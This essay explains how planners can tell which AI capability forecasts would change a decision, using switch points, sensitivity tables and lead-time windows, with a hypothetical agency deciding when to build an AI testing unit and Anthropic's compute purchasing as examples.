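# Identifying Which AI Capability Forecasts Matter for a Decision

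## What makes a forecast matter to a decision

Research groups, prediction markets, company executives and surveys of scientists have produced predictions of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach milestones such as outperforming the best human experts, and the predicted dates lie decades apart. No agency or company could act on all of these predictions, and none needs to, because most of them would not change a given plan whether they proved right or wrong. Planners in other fields have long had to pick out the few predictions that would change a plan. They start from the choice that someone has to make and ask which facts about the future it depends on.

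A decision here is a choice among options by a certain date, where the results depend partly on facts the chooser does not yet know. Decision theorists call the possible versions of those facts *states*. Suppose an agency must decide, before its budget closes, whether to build a unit for testing AI models now or put it off. Once the budget closes, it can only put it off. The states are the different dates when models dangerous enough to need such testing might arrive. Depending on its choice and the state, the agency might end up with a unit ready in time, an expensive unit with nothing to do for years, or dangerous models and nobody able to test them.

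A forecast is a statement about something still unsettled, specific enough that later events will show how good it was. It usually comes with a probability or a range. A *capability forecast* predicts what AI systems will be able to do, by when, or with what probability. In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date of a stated AI event, for example with some chance that it happens by 2030, a higher chance by 2040, and some chance that it never happens. People mostly quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median leaves out the small chance of an early date, and a plan may depend entirely on that chance.

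A forecast is *decision-relevant* if some plausible answer would change which option the planner chooses. To check this, the planner lists the answers that the evidence leaves open and works out which option would be best under each. If the same option is best every time, the planner can ignore the forecast for that decision.

### Accuracy, importance and relevance

Suppose a family has invited forty people to lunch in the garden on Saturday and must decide by Wednesday whether to hire a tent. An almanac gives the time of Saturday's sunset to the minute, but lunch will be over by four, so the family would make the same choice whatever time it gave. A forecast that mortgage rates will double is probably more important to the family than the lunch, but it has no bearing on the tent either. Although the rain forecast is rough, as forecasts three days out tend to be, it is the one worth looking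 up, because the family would skip the tent at a 5% chance of rain and hire one at 70%.

Whether a forecast matters depends on the choice it informs, and a small change in the choice can make a forecast relevant or irrelevant. Suppose the tent is cheap enough that the family would rent it if the chance of rain were above 10%. If one weather service puts the chance at 40% and another at 80%, the family would rent the tent either way, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If the company has already rented out its last tent, no forecast matters. A much better forecast that comes out on Friday is also useless if the family had to decide by Wednesday. Accuracy matters only among forecasts of something relevant to the choice. The family should prefer the more accurate of two rain forecasts, but shouldn't trade either for a perfect table of sunset times.

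Whether a forecast matters also depends on who is deciding. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two people can believe the same forecast and still choose differently, because they value different things and can do different things. An official whose first concern is security may act on a prediction that an investor more interested in new products can ignore. Language models largely drafted the review, and human researchers directed and checked the work.

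When a choice is a matter of degree, the test shouldn't be applied literally. An agency setting a budget would adjust the amount slightly in response to almost any forecast, so almost every forecast would pass a literal test. A forecast should count as mattering only if some plausible answer would change the budget so much that keeping the old figure would do noticeable harm.

The test takes the options as given, but a forecast can be useful before anyone has listed them. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument, that the process of forecasting helps to clarify the options for longer-term preparation, much as scenarios do in military planning. That seems right, and it is a reason to read forecasts widely at the start. If a forecast suggests a new option, it has changed the decision, and the planner can run the test again on the longer list.

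### How far current AI forecasts disagree

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon on largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. The update also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually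 all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

Other forecasts are much later. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted him in a debate (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The usual reference point for expert opinion is an older survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In October 2023, the 2,778 researchers they surveyed gave it, in aggregate, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. People quote the 2027 figure far less often. The survey is now three years old, and the median forecast had dropped by thirteen years in the year before it.

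Much of this spread comes from forecasting different events. METR's figure is a rate, so turning it into a date requires assuming how long a task a model must manage before it can replace, for instance, a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked for other methods partly because nobody knows that length, or whether any finite length would be enough. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use that AI completes much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark figures suggest. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR measures tasks with checkable answers and Naam is describing ordinary office work.

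Sarma and colleagues sort the events into three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, firms build it into products and ordinary work. Finally, it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. People disagree about how long the stages take. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a longer and grimmer list of what people may mean by "timelines", including the moment when AI takes over AI research and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

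Changing the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked one question about tasks and another about occupations, which they called "full automation of labor", and the median went from 2047 for the first to 2116 for the second. The two questions are nearly the same, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a worker can presumably do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore probably due more to how people respond to surveys than to anything about AI. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a large gap of this kind. A planner who treated 2027 and 2116 as the ends of a single range and aimed for the middle would be averaging answers to different questions.

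Some disagreements, though, are about how the world works, and more careful definitions won't resolve them. According to Patel, Erdil puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Erdil says they differ mainly over whether AI systems could keep making AI research more efficient for a long time on a fixed stock of computing power. This dispute doesn't affect whether to make a serious plan for such an outcome, because both think society needs one at either probability. But they disagree about whether to pause AI development now, which Erdil thinks would be premature. The difference in their probabilities may well matter to that decision, though it need not be Erdil's only reason.

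How many forecasts pass the test depends on which answers count as *plausible*. Every forecast will seem relevant to someone who counts every conceivable answer, but very few will to someone who counts only a favorite forecaster's range. Recent experience favors a wide range. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had hardly changed. By November they had moved them sharply, mostly because of a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, from which they worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by then. An agency that took its plausible range from that group alone in August would have ruled out the group's own view three months later. It is safer to include every date that informed people defend with reasons, even people the planner finds unconvincing,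 and to leave some room beyond that, although the planner will then have more forecasts to look into.

### With probabilities and without

Planners have two established ways of choosing when they do not know the state of the world. *Decision analysis*, which Ronald Howard at Stanford and Howard Raiffa at Harvard did much to develop in the 1960s, uses probabilities. For each option, the analyst multiplies the value of the result in each state by the probability of that state, then adds up the products to get the option's expected value. The analyst recommends the option with the highest expected value. This method is hard to improve on when the planner can defend the probabilities. The same calculations also show how far a probability would have to move to change the recommendation.

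Sometimes people can't agree on the probabilities, or on how actions lead to results. Planners call this *deep uncertainty* and have developed separate methods for it, many of them in water and climate planning. The analyst leaves the probabilities open, tests each option against many possible futures, and looks for a *robust* one, which does acceptably well in most of them though it may be the best in none. Defense planning has long worked similarly. Sarma and colleagues observe that defense planners prepare for a contingency without waiting for agreement on how likely it is. Mowshowitz applies much the same standard to AI, calling a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

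Decision analysts reasonably object to the second approach because judging a future plausible already amounts to roughly judging its probability. But a rough judgment is often all that people can honestly give. Two officials who would never agree on whether an event has a 15% or 50% chance may readily agree that the chance is too high to ignore. The choice between the two approaches matters less for identifying relevant forecasts, because either way the planner has to find the conditions under which a different option becomes better, and can do so before anyone has settled how likely those conditions are.

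The planner therefore does the easier steps early. The first is to name the decision, including who chooses, among which options, and by what date. A fair amount of argument about AI timelines ends at this step, because the people arguing face no choice that a different timeline would change. The planner then finds the *switch point*, the value of an uncertain quantity at which the better option changes. If every plausible forecast lies on the same side of it, the planner can choose without reading more forecasts.

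If they fall on both sides, the planner checks the timing. Any measure has a *lead time*, the period between the decision to start it and the day it is ready. Dangerous models might arrive so soon that a testing unit begun today would miss them, or so late that a unit begun some years from now would be ready anyway. Starting now doesn't help the agency in either case, so the planner can set aside forecasts that differ only about those dates. The remaining dispute is often about only a few years. Only then is it worth estimating how much better a decision the agency could expect to make if it learned more about those years first. Studies cost money, and waiting for them uses up time the unit needs, so the agency may do better to choose using the forecasts it already has.

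## Finding the point at which the choice changes

The simplest way to calculate a switch point is the *cost-loss model* from weather forecasting, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. Suppose ice may form on a road tonight. The highway authority can pay a cost *C* to grit the road, whether or not ice forms, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if it does. When the chance of ice is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* a night on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking once the probability passes 10%.

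Grit doesn't prevent every accident. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, allow for this by dividing the loss into a part that action can prevent and a part that it can't. Let *e* be the share that action prevents. Then acting costs *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average and doing nothing costs *pL*. The unpreventable part, *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, is in both sums, so it cancels, and acting is better when

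*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the switch point. It rises if the precaution costs more or works less well, and falls if the loss is larger. The planner can calculate it before seeing any forecast, because *C*, *e* and *L* describe the precaution and the damage, and only *p* describes the weather.

Each user therefore has a different switch point. Richardson collects published estimates of the ratio of cost to loss, including 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners. If both face an 8% chance of a damaging frost, the orchard owner should protect the trees, but the road crew should not grit the roads. A forecaster who reports only "frost" or "no frost" has in effect picked one threshold for everybody. Richardson calculated the benefit of a yes/no forecast of rain issued five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 would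 have had up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 would have had none. A forecaster who quotes only the median of an AI timeline likewise applies a 50% threshold for every user.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, calls the same quantity a *switching value* and defines it as the value that a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being good value for money. Officials are to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with an initial cost of £2 million. Its benefits are worth £3.54 million in today's money and its running costs £958,000, so the initial cost could rise by 29%, to £2.582 million, before the project stopped paying for itself. A department needs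 a better cost estimate if its projects usually overrun by 40%, but not if they usually overrun by 10%.

### The evaluation unit

The agency that is considering a unit for testing AI models can do the same calculation. It can start the unit now or decide at next year's review, and starting now costs $40 million more. Suppose a certain dangerous capability arrives in the period when the unit would be ready only if the agency started it now. The capability would cause $500 million in damage without the unit, and the unit would prevent 80% of that. Only arrivals in that period count towards *p*. These figures are invented. The table gives the costs that depend on the choice, in millions of dollars.

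| | Capability arrives in that period | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 140 | 40 |
| Decide next year | 500 | 0 |

The $140 million is the $40 million extra cost of starting now plus the $100 million of damage that the unit fails to prevent. The switch point is 40 / (0.8 × 500), or 10%.

Now suppose that one forecaster puts the probability at 25% and another at 60%. The first thinks the capability will probably not arrive in that period, and the second thinks it probably will. At 25%, starting now costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of damage on average, a net gain of $60 million. At 60%, the net gain is $200 million. Both forecasters would start now, so the agency can decide without settling their disagreement.

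Two other forecasters, at 8% and 12%, are much closer together but on opposite sides of the switch point, so their disagreement changes the choice. The choice makes little difference, however, because the options are almost equally good near the switch point. If the true probability is 12% and the agency waits, it is worse off by $8 million on average.

People with very different AI forecasts sometimes agree on a choice. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk, two such camps list what they have in common. One camp wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. When the essay came out, the camp's three members had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people. The other camp, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and expects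 people to remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years. Both camps want governments to build the expertise to track AI and see a role for governments in evaluating models. But the essay doesn't include the cost of these measures, and the two camps might well disagree about a government unit for this work if it cost a hundred times as much.

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar result by sorting policies by how much their value depends on timelines. They consider the ability to evaluate AI systems worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route, but they think aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short.

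### Changing one estimate at a time

The agency's other three figures are estimates too. *One-way sensitivity analysis* means changing one estimate, holding the rest fixed and recalculating. In HM Treasury's invented project, the analysts fear that equipment will cost 20% or even 40% more than they expected, which would reduce the project's net value from £582,000 to £507,000 or £432,000. Each 20% increase lowers the net value by about £75,000, so equipment would have to cost roughly two and a half times the estimate before the project stopped being worthwhile. The analysts' worst scenario is only a 40% increase, so a better forecast of equipment prices wouldn't affect the decision.

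For the evaluation unit, the starting point is the lower of the two forecasts, 25%. The next table gives the value each estimate would have to reach, with the others unchanged, for waiting to become the better option.

| Quantity | Estimate | Waiting becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival in the period | 25% | below 10% |
| Share of the loss that the unit prevents | 80% | below 32% |
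| Loss without the unit | $500 million | below $200 million |
| Extra cost of starting now | $40 million | above $100 million |

To change the choice on its own, any one of the four estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 2.5. This is because the unit prevents $100 million of damage on average, which is 2.5 times the extra cost, and the formula only multiplies and divides. Since the factor is the same for every estimate, the agency has to decide which one to check by judging which could most easily be wrong by that much.

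An error in the extra cost probably wouldn't change the choice. HM Treasury warns that officials habitually underestimate costs and tells them to adjust for it, but a 50% overrun would raise the switch point only to 15%. The 80% figure looks much shakier, because it depends on how well a unit that doesn't exist yet will test models that nobody has built, and on whether anyone will act on what it finds. If the unit prevents less than 32% of the loss, the agency should wait. The most useful forecast may therefore be about how well the measure works and have little to do with AI progress. The agency could look for evidence that people arguing about timelines rarely collect, such as how often existing evaluators have found a dangerous capability before release and what the developer did next.

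In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what share of its annual output the United States should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The baseline assumes a single 1% risk ten years away, of which spending could remove at most half, and values an American life at $10 million. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%, and if it could remove four-fifths, 20.8%. In this model, then, a fourfold difference in the date affects the answer less than a fourfold difference in how much of the risk spending can remove. Jones chose these ranges, and a wider range of dates might change the comparison. Still, someone advising on that budget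 with time to investigate only one of the two should probably investigate how much of the risk spending can remove.

### Changing two estimates together

A *two-way sensitivity analysis* changes two quantities at once. If the cost stays at $40 million and the loss at $500 million, the choice changes where *p* × *e* equals 40/500, or 0.08. Many pairs of values give that product, such as 10% and 80%, or 25% and 32%. The table shows the average gain from starting now, in millions of dollars, for several pairs. A minus sign means waiting is better.

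| Probability of arrival | Unit prevents 20% | Prevents 40% | Prevents 60% | Prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −35 | −30 | −25 | −20 |
| 10% | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| 25% | −15 | +10 | +35 | +60 |
| 60% | +20 | +80 | +140 | +200 |

The dispute between 25% and 60% affects the choice in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand column, so the agency needs some idea of how well its unit will work before it can say whether it needs a better capability forecast. Even a perfect unit repays its extra cost only if the probability is above 8%. An official who is sure that the probability is lower can skip studies of how good evaluators are.

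Water planners draw the same kind of boundary with physical quantities. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs by Brown and colleagues. They started with the option of leaving the reservoirs alone and a requirement that the system have a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. They then worked backward to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the system would fall short. Extra rain can make up for the evaporation caused by more heat, so the boundary on their chart is a sloping line. Climate scientists then only have to judge which side of the line the future climate will be on, which is much easier than predicting the climate itself. But, as Helgeson points out, the planner no longer distinguishes a climate that is slightly too dry from one that is disastrously dry. The line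 was also calculated for the existing reservoirs, so it may be less useful for judging a different option.

Two-way tables also show that changing one estimate at a time can mislead. Suppose the agency's figures are all somewhat too optimistic. The probability is really 20%, the unit prevents 60% of the loss, the loss is $400 million and the extra cost is $50 million. None of these errors alone comes near the factor of 2.5 that would change the choice, but together they change it, because the unit now prevents an average of $48 million in damage at an extra cost of $50 million.

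Jones's model has the same weakness. When Jones changed the inputs one at a time, the best level of spending never fell below 5% of GDP. When all the uncertain inputs were drawn at random in ten million runs, the best level was zero in 33.1% of them. Part of the difference comes from the ranges, because the random draws went down to no risk and completely ineffective spending, while the single changes stopped well short of both. The rest arises because the model multiplies risk by the effectiveness of spending, so a moderately low risk combined with moderately ineffective spending can be enough to make the best level zero.

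The two quantities may also be related. The forecaster who says 60% presumably believes that AI is advancing very fast, and a new unit may cope badly with such fast progress. If that forecaster also thinks the unit would prevent only 10% of the loss, the product is 0.06, and the agency should wait. The other forecaster, who expects slower progress and a unit that works as planned, has a product of 0.20 and would start now. The more alarming forecast therefore gives a weaker case for the unit, though perhaps a stronger one for some other measure. An agency that asked only for probabilities would count both forecasters as supporters of the unit, so it should also ask each forecaster how well the measure would work in the future they expect.

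### When one option is better everywhere

Sometimes there is no switch point. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells a story that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. He should therefore buy now, without waiting for the election or reading any polls.

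In decision theory, an option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The chooser can then ignore every forecast of which state will come about. Starting the unit now would dominate waiting if, for instance, its staff replaced contractors who cost the agency more than $40 million over the same year, because the agency would then gain even if the capability never arrived. Waiting would dominate if an early start cost more than $400 million extra, because that is the most damage the unit could prevent if the capability arrived.

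Savage admitted that the principle seldom settles a decision on its own. More often, one option is better at every plausible probability but not at every possible one. That is enough for practical purposes.

Savage's argument also holds only if the choice doesn't affect the event. Pearl gives a counterexample from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the election is for mayor, the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. The purchase is a good deal once either candidate has won, but it may still be a terrible idea before the election. Pearl therefore requires that the act not cause a change in the event's probability, though the two may be statistically associated.

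The agency's choice could fail this requirement, since a developer who learned that a testing unit was about to open might rush to release a model before it opened. The agency would then need to forecast the chance of arrival both if it starts now and if it waits. With its present figures, it needn't worry much about this effect. If the chance is 25% when the agency waits, announcing the unit would have to push it above 85% before waiting became the better choice. Close to the switch point, a much smaller increase would be enough.

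### Forecasting the difference between the options

A planner can be very uncertain about the future and still be quite sure what to do. *Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?* (Reichert and Borsuk, 2005) discusses the worry that models of lakes, rivers and other environmental systems usually give a very wide range of possible results, often much wider than the difference between the expected results of different policies. The choice of policy then appears to have hardly any effect, and the model appears useless for choosing one.

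Suppose that misuse of AI could cause anywhere from $1 billion to $50 billion in damage over the next five years. That range is far wider than the $400 million that the unit could prevent, but the agency doesn't need to narrow it. The rest of the damage would happen under both options, so it cancels, just as the unpreventable part of the loss cancels in the calculation by Zhu and colleagues. The agency has to forecast only the difference that starting now would make, and it can know that fairly well while knowing very little about the total.

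A forecast that sounds minor can also matter a great deal if it affects the difference between the options. Suppose a new law required developers to test their own models, and those tests prevented half of the $500 million loss. The unit could then prevent only 80% of the remaining $250 million, and the switch point would double to 20%. The forecaster at 25% would still favor starting now, but narrowly. A good forecast of whether the law will pass might help the agency more than additional AI timelines.

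HM Treasury suggests asking what value of an input would make an option's net benefit negative, and what value would make it less attractive than another option on the shortlist. When an agency has a real alternative, the second question is the relevant one, because a unit could be worth its cost compared with doing nothing and still be a worse use of the money than another measure.

### Where the calculation breaks down

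The switch point depends on which options the agency considers. Helgeson observes that the standard methods of decision theory take a complete table of options and states as given, and offer little advice on how to draw one up. Suppose someone at the agency proposes a third option, paying an outside laboratory $10 million to be on call during the period in question. The laboratory would prevent 40% of the loss, or $200 million, so hiring it beats waiting once the probability passes 5%. Starting the full unit costs another $30 million and prevents another $200 million, so it beats the laboratory only above 15%. These two switch points replace the old one of 10%. The agency would now hire the laboratory whether the forecast was 8% or 12%, but a disagreement between 12% and 18%, which didn't affect the choice before, now does. An agency that commissions forecasts before looking for other options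 may therefore pay for forecasts that don't help it choose.

The calculation also needs a figure for the loss, and Zhu and colleagues concede that some losses, such as deaths, have no obvious price. For benefits that can't be priced, HM Treasury advises working out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then asking whether it is likely to be worth that much. At a probability of 25%, and with a unit that prevents 80% of the loss, starting now is better if the loss is worth more than $200 million. Jones takes a value of $10 million per life from American policy, which puts the threshold at 20 deaths. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the capability would kill a hundred people or ten thousand and still agree that the loss would exceed the threshold.

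The formula gives poor guidance when the possible loss is enormous. If the agency enters $500 billion, the switch point falls to 0.01%, and hardly any forecaster would defend a lower probability. The formula then favors buying the unit, but it would also favor buying a second one, and almost any other precaution that might help a little. Sarma and colleagues report that critics make this complaint about the usual case for planning on short timelines, which is that preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early. They argue that a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify any amount of spending, and that the harms of excessive caution are real but harder to see. The critics are right about the formula as it stands, because it compares one precaution with doing nothing, whereas the agency could spend the money on other precautions against the same catastrophe. When the agency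 compares those precautions with each other, the size of the catastrophe largely cancels out, and the forecasts that matter are the ones about which precaution would prevent more of it.

Finally, the people who have to agree may have different switch points. Richardson notes that the basic model assumes a user who cares only about average expense over the long run. That is reasonable for a highway authority, which faces hundreds of cold nights, but the agency faces this choice only once. If its director thinks losing $500 million in a single incident would be as bad as losing $1.5 billion, the director's switch point falls to about 3%. A finance minister might instead think that spending $40 million on testing means giving up something worth $120 million to the public, which would raise the minister's switch point to 30%.

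The estimates of 25% and 60% fall on the same side of the director's switch point but on opposite sides of the minister's, so the forecasters' dispute affects only the minister's choice. A better forecast might still bring the director and the minister to the same choice. Both would start now if the probability were 45%, but at 20% they would choose differently however good the forecast was. It helps to work out both switch points before commissioning research, because an apparent disagreement about AI timelines may be about what else the $40 million could buy.

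## How preparation time picks out the part of a timeline that matters

The evaluation unit takes 18 months to build and the agency's next review is 12 months away, so the unit opens in month 18 if the agency starts now and in month 30 if it waits. Starting now makes no difference if the dangerous capability arrives in month 10, before the unit could open, or in month 40, when it would be open either way. The agency therefore needs the probability that the capability arrives between month 18 and month 30, which is its *decision window*.

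The part of a timeline that matters for a measure begins when the measure's lead time ends and lasts as long as the wait for the next chance to decide. If a measure takes six months to prepare and the agency reviews its decisions yearly, that window runs from month 6 to month 18. Agencies with different lead times or review schedules may therefore need to look at different parts of the same timeline.

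Suppose two forecasters give the agency these probabilities for the date of arrival:

| | Before month 18 | Months 18 to 30 | After month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Late forecaster | 10% | 15% | 75% |

The early forecaster's median is month 18, while the late forecaster's is somewhere beyond month 30 and could be decades away. But both put 15% of their probability in the window, which is above the switch point of 10%, and under either forecast starting now prevents $60 million of damage on average for an extra $40 million. The agency can start the unit without deciding which of them is right. Conversely, two forecasters who share a median of month 36 might put 5% and 30% in the window, and the agency would have to choose between them.

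The early forecaster's 50% chance that dangerous models arrive before the unit could open still matters for deciding whether to take a faster measure, which is the only remedy in that case. Suppose the agency could borrow testers from another department within three months for $30 million, and that they would prevent 20% of the loss, or $100 million. Borrowing them now is worthwhile if the chance that dangerous models arrive between months 3 and 15 is above 30%. The early forecaster might well put that chance at 40%, while the late forecaster can't put it above 10%. They would then disagree about borrowing testers even though they agree about the unit. Sarma and colleagues similarly concede that, under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to be useful.

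The window has sharp edges only because the example treats the damage as a single event. Fraud builds up over time, so a unit that opens late can still prevent some of it. Suppose the $500 million of damage accumulates evenly over the two years after the capability arrives. If the capability arrives in month 12, opening the unit in month 18 instead of month 30 prevents an additional $200 million, half of the $400 million that a unit open throughout would prevent. If arrival is equally likely at any time within each column of the table, starting now prevents an average of about $107 million under the early forecaster's figures but only $33 million under the late forecaster's. The unit costs an extra $40 million, so starting now is worthwhile only under the early forecaster's figures. Before ignoring the early part of a timeline, the agency should ask whether the harm would come all at once.

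An agency that can reconsider more often has a shorter window. If the review were six months away, the window would run from month 18 to month 24 and contain perhaps half the probability. Waiting six months would also save only about $20 million, so the switch point would halve to 5%. An agency that reconsidered every month would weigh a saving of about $3.3 million against the chance of arrival in the single month that lies 18 months ahead, and should start once that chance passes roughly 0.8%. Both forecasters' 15%, spread evenly over the year, comes to 1.25% a month, which is above that switch point.

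The lead time is also an estimate. If hiring and security clearances extend the work to 24 months, the window moves to months 24 to 36, and a forecast that the capability will arrive in month 20 no longer gives the agency a reason to start. A one-month error in the lead time can therefore affect the decision as much as a one-month error in the forecast. The agency can probably reduce the error in the lead time more easily, by asking how long other departments took to set up technical units.

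### Waiting for evidence and starting in stages

If the agency waits until the month-12 review to start the unit, the unit won't be ready until month 30, because it takes 18 months to prepare. Waiting would let the agency decide with more knowledge of AI progress, but that knowledge would help with a capability that arrives before month 30 only if the agency had already arranged a faster way to respond.

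It can do that by starting in stages. Suppose that recruiting senior staff, arranging clearances and finding a site take the first 12 months but cost only $8 million of the $40 million, and that the agency can stop at the review without paying the rest. By then it will know whether models can pass an easier test, which they tend to pass before they gain the dangerous capability. The agency thinks there is a 25% chance that they will. If they do, the chance that the capability arrives in the window is 50%, and if they don't, it is about 3%, which gives a weighted average of the original 15%.

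A full start still gains $20 million on average. With a staged start, the agency first spends $8 million. In the quarter of cases where models pass the test, it spends another $32 million and prevents $200 million of damage on average. Otherwise it stops, because spending the remaining $32 million would prevent only about $13 million of damage. The average gain is $34 million. Staging helps because the slow steps are cheap. If the first stage cost $30 million, the remaining $10 million would be worth spending whatever the test showed, and the agency would gain nothing by splitting the work.

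A commitment is *reversible* to the extent that stopping partway would avoid the rest of its cost. The more reversible it is, the less confidence the planner needs before starting. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to let observed effects, such as job losses, trigger help for workers. But they add that the programs behind it, such as retraining and portable benefits, take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to build them before the job losses appear. A government can therefore do the slow legal work early and delay the large payments until they are needed. However, Sarma and colleagues also warn that starting and stopping research programs whenever timelines shift is expensive and may let competitors get ahead.

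### Ordering computers before the revenue arrives

An AI company faces the same problem with far larger sums when it buys *compute*, the computing capacity on which it trains models and runs them for customers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that in an interview on February 13, 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, didn't buy more computers if it expected such powerful AI so soon. Amodei answered, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it takes a year or two to build and reserve data centers. Anthropic therefore had to order capacity for 2027 without knowing its 2027 revenue.

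Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026 it was running at $10 billion a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would raise that rate to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei supposed that the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years, to serve that demand. The table shows what would happen to such an order if growth fell short.

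| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly under tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even the $200 billion shortfall is twenty times what Anthropic was earning per year when Amodei spoke. He said no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy in that case, let alone if growth were fivefold or a year late. Anthropic had therefore bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for tenfold growth, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

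In the interview, Amodei had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and was 90% confident that it would within ten. Amodei was less certain how long the revenue would take to follow, and estimated one or two years, or at a stretch five. Amodei also found it hard to imagine the industry earning less than trillions of dollars before 2030. That forecast barely helps a company decide on an order for the end of 2027, because the company could be right about 2030 and still go bankrupt in 2028.

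Patel objected that if the geniuses were coming, they would be worth $5 trillion even if no bank or drug company wanted to hire them, because they could start companies or speed up AI research. A rival that bought $1 trillion of compute a year would then pull ahead of one that bought $300 billion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain but said the rival might go bankrupt first, and that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 anyway. Patel thought Amodei's caution was sensible but implied that he expected the geniuses to be a long way off. That doesn't follow. An even chance of success within a couple of years is a very short timeline by most standards, but it leaves an even chance of being late, which is far too great a risk if being late would destroy the company.

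How much compute to order depends on the costs of ordering too much and too little. In a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel, each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in three dollars of revenue. An extra dollar of capacity then gains $2 if customers want it and loses $1 if they don't, so it is worth ordering whenever the chance that they will want it is above one in three. A company interested only in average profit would therefore order more than its median forecast of demand. The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to order less, because a company that fails loses its future profits as well as what it spent on idle machines. If a company that runs short can rent compute at twice the price, ordering the extra dollar in advance saves it only $1, and the threshold rises to one in two.

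### What the shortage cost

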